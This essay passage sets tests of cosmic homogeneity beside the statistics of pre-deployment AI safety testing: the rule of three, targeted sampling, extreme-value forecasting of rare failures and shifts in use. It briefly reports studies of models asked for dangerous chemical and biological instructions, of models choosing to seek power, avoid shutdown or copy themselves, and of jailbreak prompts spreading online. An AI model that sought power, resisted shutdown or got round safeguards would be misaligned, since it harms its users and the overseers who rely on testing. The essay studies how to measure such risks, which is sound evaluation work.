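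This is a good way to test for a giant void centred on us, which counts of DESI's galaxies can't rule out. Some cosmologists proposed such a void as an alternative to dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Space would expand faster inside the void than outside, so distant gas would move away from us relative to the CMB. According to *Confirmation of the Copernican principle at Gpc radial scale and above* (Zhang and Stebbins, 2010), a void large enough to replace dark energy would typically give the gas a speed of at least 10,000 kilometres per second, about 27 times our own speed relative to the CMB.

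Because gas is patchy, the effect would add small warm and cool spots to the CMB. Zhang and Stebbins estimated this pattern's strength at 80 square microkelvins or more, but two telescopes had already set upper limits of 6.5 and 8. In a more detailed calculation, voids that matched the observed brightness of distant supernovae typically produced over 1,000 square microkelvins.

They also found that the expansion rate in a shell about 1,000 *h*⁻¹ Mpc thick can differ from the overall rate by only about 1 percent. These limits assume that the CMB has no large-scale motion of its own, so they might not hold in a universe with rather contrived initial conditions. Astronomers can now measure the effect much more precisely, which should allow better tests of homogeneity. *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2024) reports a reconstruction of gas velocities at 3.8 sigma, and *Measurement of the galaxy-velocity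 power spectrum of DESI tracers* (2026) a detection of the effect at 20.8 sigma.

Another way to look inside the cone is to study old stars. A galaxy's spectrum shows roughly when its stars formed, which can be long before the light left the galaxy. Hoyle, Tojeiro and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Homogeneity with Galaxy Star Formation Histories*, divided about 85,000 luminous red galaxies into 120 blocks, using 12 patches of sky and 10 ranges of distance. They estimated how much star formation occurred in each block between 11.5 and 13.4 billion years ago. They found no sign of large-scale variation among the blocks and, with 95 percent confidence, put any such variation below 5.8 percent.

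That limit depends on models of how stars age. It also doesn't rule out a real change that depends only on distance from Earth, because Hoyle and colleagues treated differences between the averages of the ten distance ranges as a side effect of converting dates. Redrawn redshifts can hide such a change in a similar way. The gas measurements are therefore better evidence against a void centred on us.

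### Beyond the horizon

Neither test covers anything beyond our horizon, the edge of the observable universe. Manchak (2025), in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It*, repeats the cosmologist George Ellis's comparison to an ant on a sand dune in the Sahara, which might conclude that the whole world is sand dunes because cities and oceans are too far away to see.

The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield (2014) similarly argues in *On Under-determination in Cosmology* that the cosmological principle holds up well inside our past light cone but is very hard to justify for the universe as a whole. He finds the Copernican principle, a common justification, unconvincing because there could be selection effects (observers may be more common in unusual regions). He recommends the work of the philosopher Claus Beisbart, who is also sceptical of such justifications.

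Even unlimited observation might not reveal the universe's overall structure. As an analogy, Norton (2009), in *Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, describes an ant on an endless flat sheet of paper that can see only the 10,000 square feet around it. If the sheet were instead a cylinder a mile in circumference, the ant's view would be exactly the same as on the flat sheet, wherever it stood.

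In 1977, the philosopher David Malament conjectured that almost every universe allowed by general relativity has a different counterpart that its inhabitants couldn't distinguish from their own. Manchak (2009) proved this in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?* by linking infinitely many copies of a universe in a chain, using wormholes that chosen observers can't see. Every observer in the original universe then has a counterpart in the chain who sees exactly the same things. Even if all the original observers pooled their data, they couldn't tell which universe they were in. Assuming that the laws of physics are the same everywhere doesn't help, because the chain obeys them too.

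Fano and Cinti object in *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene!* (2021) that such universes aren't physically reasonable, and propose an extra condition that excludes them. Manchak accepts that the chain may be artificial, but needs it only to show that observations can't logically settle the question. The objection also doesn't answer Ellis's simpler worry that the average density of matter could change gradually beyond the horizon, without any wormholes.

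Norton points out that we can still reason from experience. Nobody has ever seen a wormhole, so it seems sensible not to expect one, but it is hard to say what justifies this inference. For a radioactive atom, quantum theory gives a 50 percent chance of decay in each half-life, so we can be 99.9 percent sure that it will decay within ten half-lives. General relativity gives no such probabilities for what lies beyond the horizon.

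Cosmologists can avoid the problem by making claims only about the observable universe, but developers can't limit their claims to observed use, because they have to decide whether to release a model before anyone has used it.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a developer checks 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no failures of some serious kind. If each conversation has the same independent probability *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is

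(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent samples is 5 percent when *np* is about 3. A developer who sees none can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or 3 per 100,000 when *n* is 100,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in medicine, where doctors need to know how common a complication could be even if no patient has had it yet. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives a more exact formula for this limit, which at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

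To rule out a rate of 1 in 10 million, the developer needs about 30 million conversations without a failure. If one failure turns up, it needs about 47 million. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is about 90 percent. Yet we would expect 100 such failures if people had a billion conversations with the model.

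Grading errors add to the work. If the grader misses half of all failures, the developer needs 60 million clean conversations instead of 30 million. If it also wrongly flags one in 100,000 conversations, people will have to read about 600 flagged transcripts to check that none contains a real failure.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states that for any testing budget, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result is weak evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. A stricter grader that counts borderline replies can make harm common enough to measure, but the measured rate then covers all replies that are borderline or worse, and may be a poor guide to how often the most serious ones occur.

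There may also be many kinds of failure that are each too rare to have appeared. A classic way to estimate their combined rate is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of conversations. If five kinds of failure each appeared once in 100,000 conversations, we would expect about 1 in 20,000 future conversations to contain a kind nobody had seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this rate that stays valid however often evaluators check it while collecting data.

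### Sampling where failures are likely

A developer who knows which kinds of conversation a failure occurs in can test for it with far fewer conversations. If all failures of some kind occur in conversations about laboratory chemistry, which make up 1 percent of use, then an overall rate of 1 in 10 million is a rate of 1 in 100,000 within chemistry. To rule out that rate, 300,000 chemistry conversations without a failure are enough.

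But this works only if the failures are confined to chemistry. If the developer has checked only 100,000 conversations on other topics, the failure rate there could still be 3 per 100,000, about 300 times the rate the developer wanted to rule out.

A safer approach is to sample the risky part heavily and the rest more lightly, then weight the results by each part's share of use. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for rare failures. Suppose the developer checks 300,000 chemistry conversations and 300,000 others, and finds six failures, all in chemistry. The estimated overall rate is

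0.01 × 6/300,000 = 2 in 10 million.

A single failure outside chemistry would add 0.99/300,000, or 33 in 10 million, to the estimate, raising it to 35 in 10 million. So the estimate is precise only if failures outside chemistry are extremely rare, and 300,000 conversations are too few to show that they are.

### Forecasting from near misses

A request that produces a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts will almost always look safe if testers try it once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each request's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, either by generating many replies or by calculating the probability of a particular reply directly from the model. They then used the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger deployment.

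Their method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. If *p* is the failure probability that only one request in *n* exceeds, then under this assumption −ln *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

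For example, suppose a test of 1,000 requests gives the first two rows of this table:

| One request in | Fails at least this often | −ln *p* | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 6.9 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4.6 | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 3.1 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | 2.0 | Forecast |

Each value of −ln *p* is two thirds of the one above it. We should therefore expect a deployment with 100,000 requests to include about one that fails at least 13 percent of the time, although the riskiest request in the test failed only 1 percent of the time. (Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten riskiest requests instead of relying on two points.)

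They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against samples of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more.

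The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This advantage matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

They also tested whether different instructions would make a model choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere in multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest predicted probability was 5 percentage points overall and 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the unwanted answer more likely than not. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does when it can act freely.

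Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, and the deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. A developer with 1,000 test requests and a billion real ones has to extrapolate by a factor of a million, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds that far.

Extrapolation also can't reveal a kind of request that is missing from the test. Suppose one request in 50,000 includes an unusual type of file that makes the system fail half the time. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98 percent chance of containing no such file, and the failure probabilities of ordinary requests don't reflect the problem.

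### Uses that don't exist yet

All these methods assume that future requests will resemble past ones. Williams and colleagues list reasons they might not, including new applications, new tools and world events. If a developer lets an assistant make payments, for instance, old conversations can't show how often it will pay the wrong person. Reweighting and targeted sampling don't help, because there is nothing relevant to sample. New users cause a similar problem if they want things that existing users never ask for.

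Releasing a model can also change how people use it. People who find that a new model is more reliable may give it harder tasks and more access to their files and accounts. Suppose the new model fails half as often as the old one on both ordinary conversations and tasks with access to live systems, but those tasks become ten times as common:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use with access to live systems | 1% | 10% |
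| Failure rate with access | 2% | 1% |
| Failure rate without access | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.12% | 0.145% |

The new model is safer on each kind of task, but its overall failure rate is higher. A forecast based on the old mix of tasks would have been 0.06 percent, less than half the real rate. The failures may also do more harm, since more of them affect live systems.

Jones and colleagues note that adversaries may also adjust their requests to the model they are attacking. If someone discovers a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards and posts it online, a request that was one in 10 million on Monday could be one in 10,000 by Friday. A sample taken before the discovery would not show this increase, even if it was representative at the time.

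A developer can learn about new uses sooner by releasing a model to a small share of users first. If 1 million early conversations contain no serious failures, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate among those users is below 3 in a million. But early users may be unusually enthusiastic or skilled, so the developer needs to keep sampling as access widens. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the riskiest requests during deployment and updating the forecast as new data arrive.

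Cosmologists have firmer grounds for extrapolating than AI developers do, at least within the observable universe. The law of gravity lets them calculate how matter should clump over billions of years, and they can check the calculation against galaxies at many distances. We know of no comparable law that predicts what people will ask a new model to do, so a developer's forecast can become outdated within weeks, even if it was based on a fair sample.
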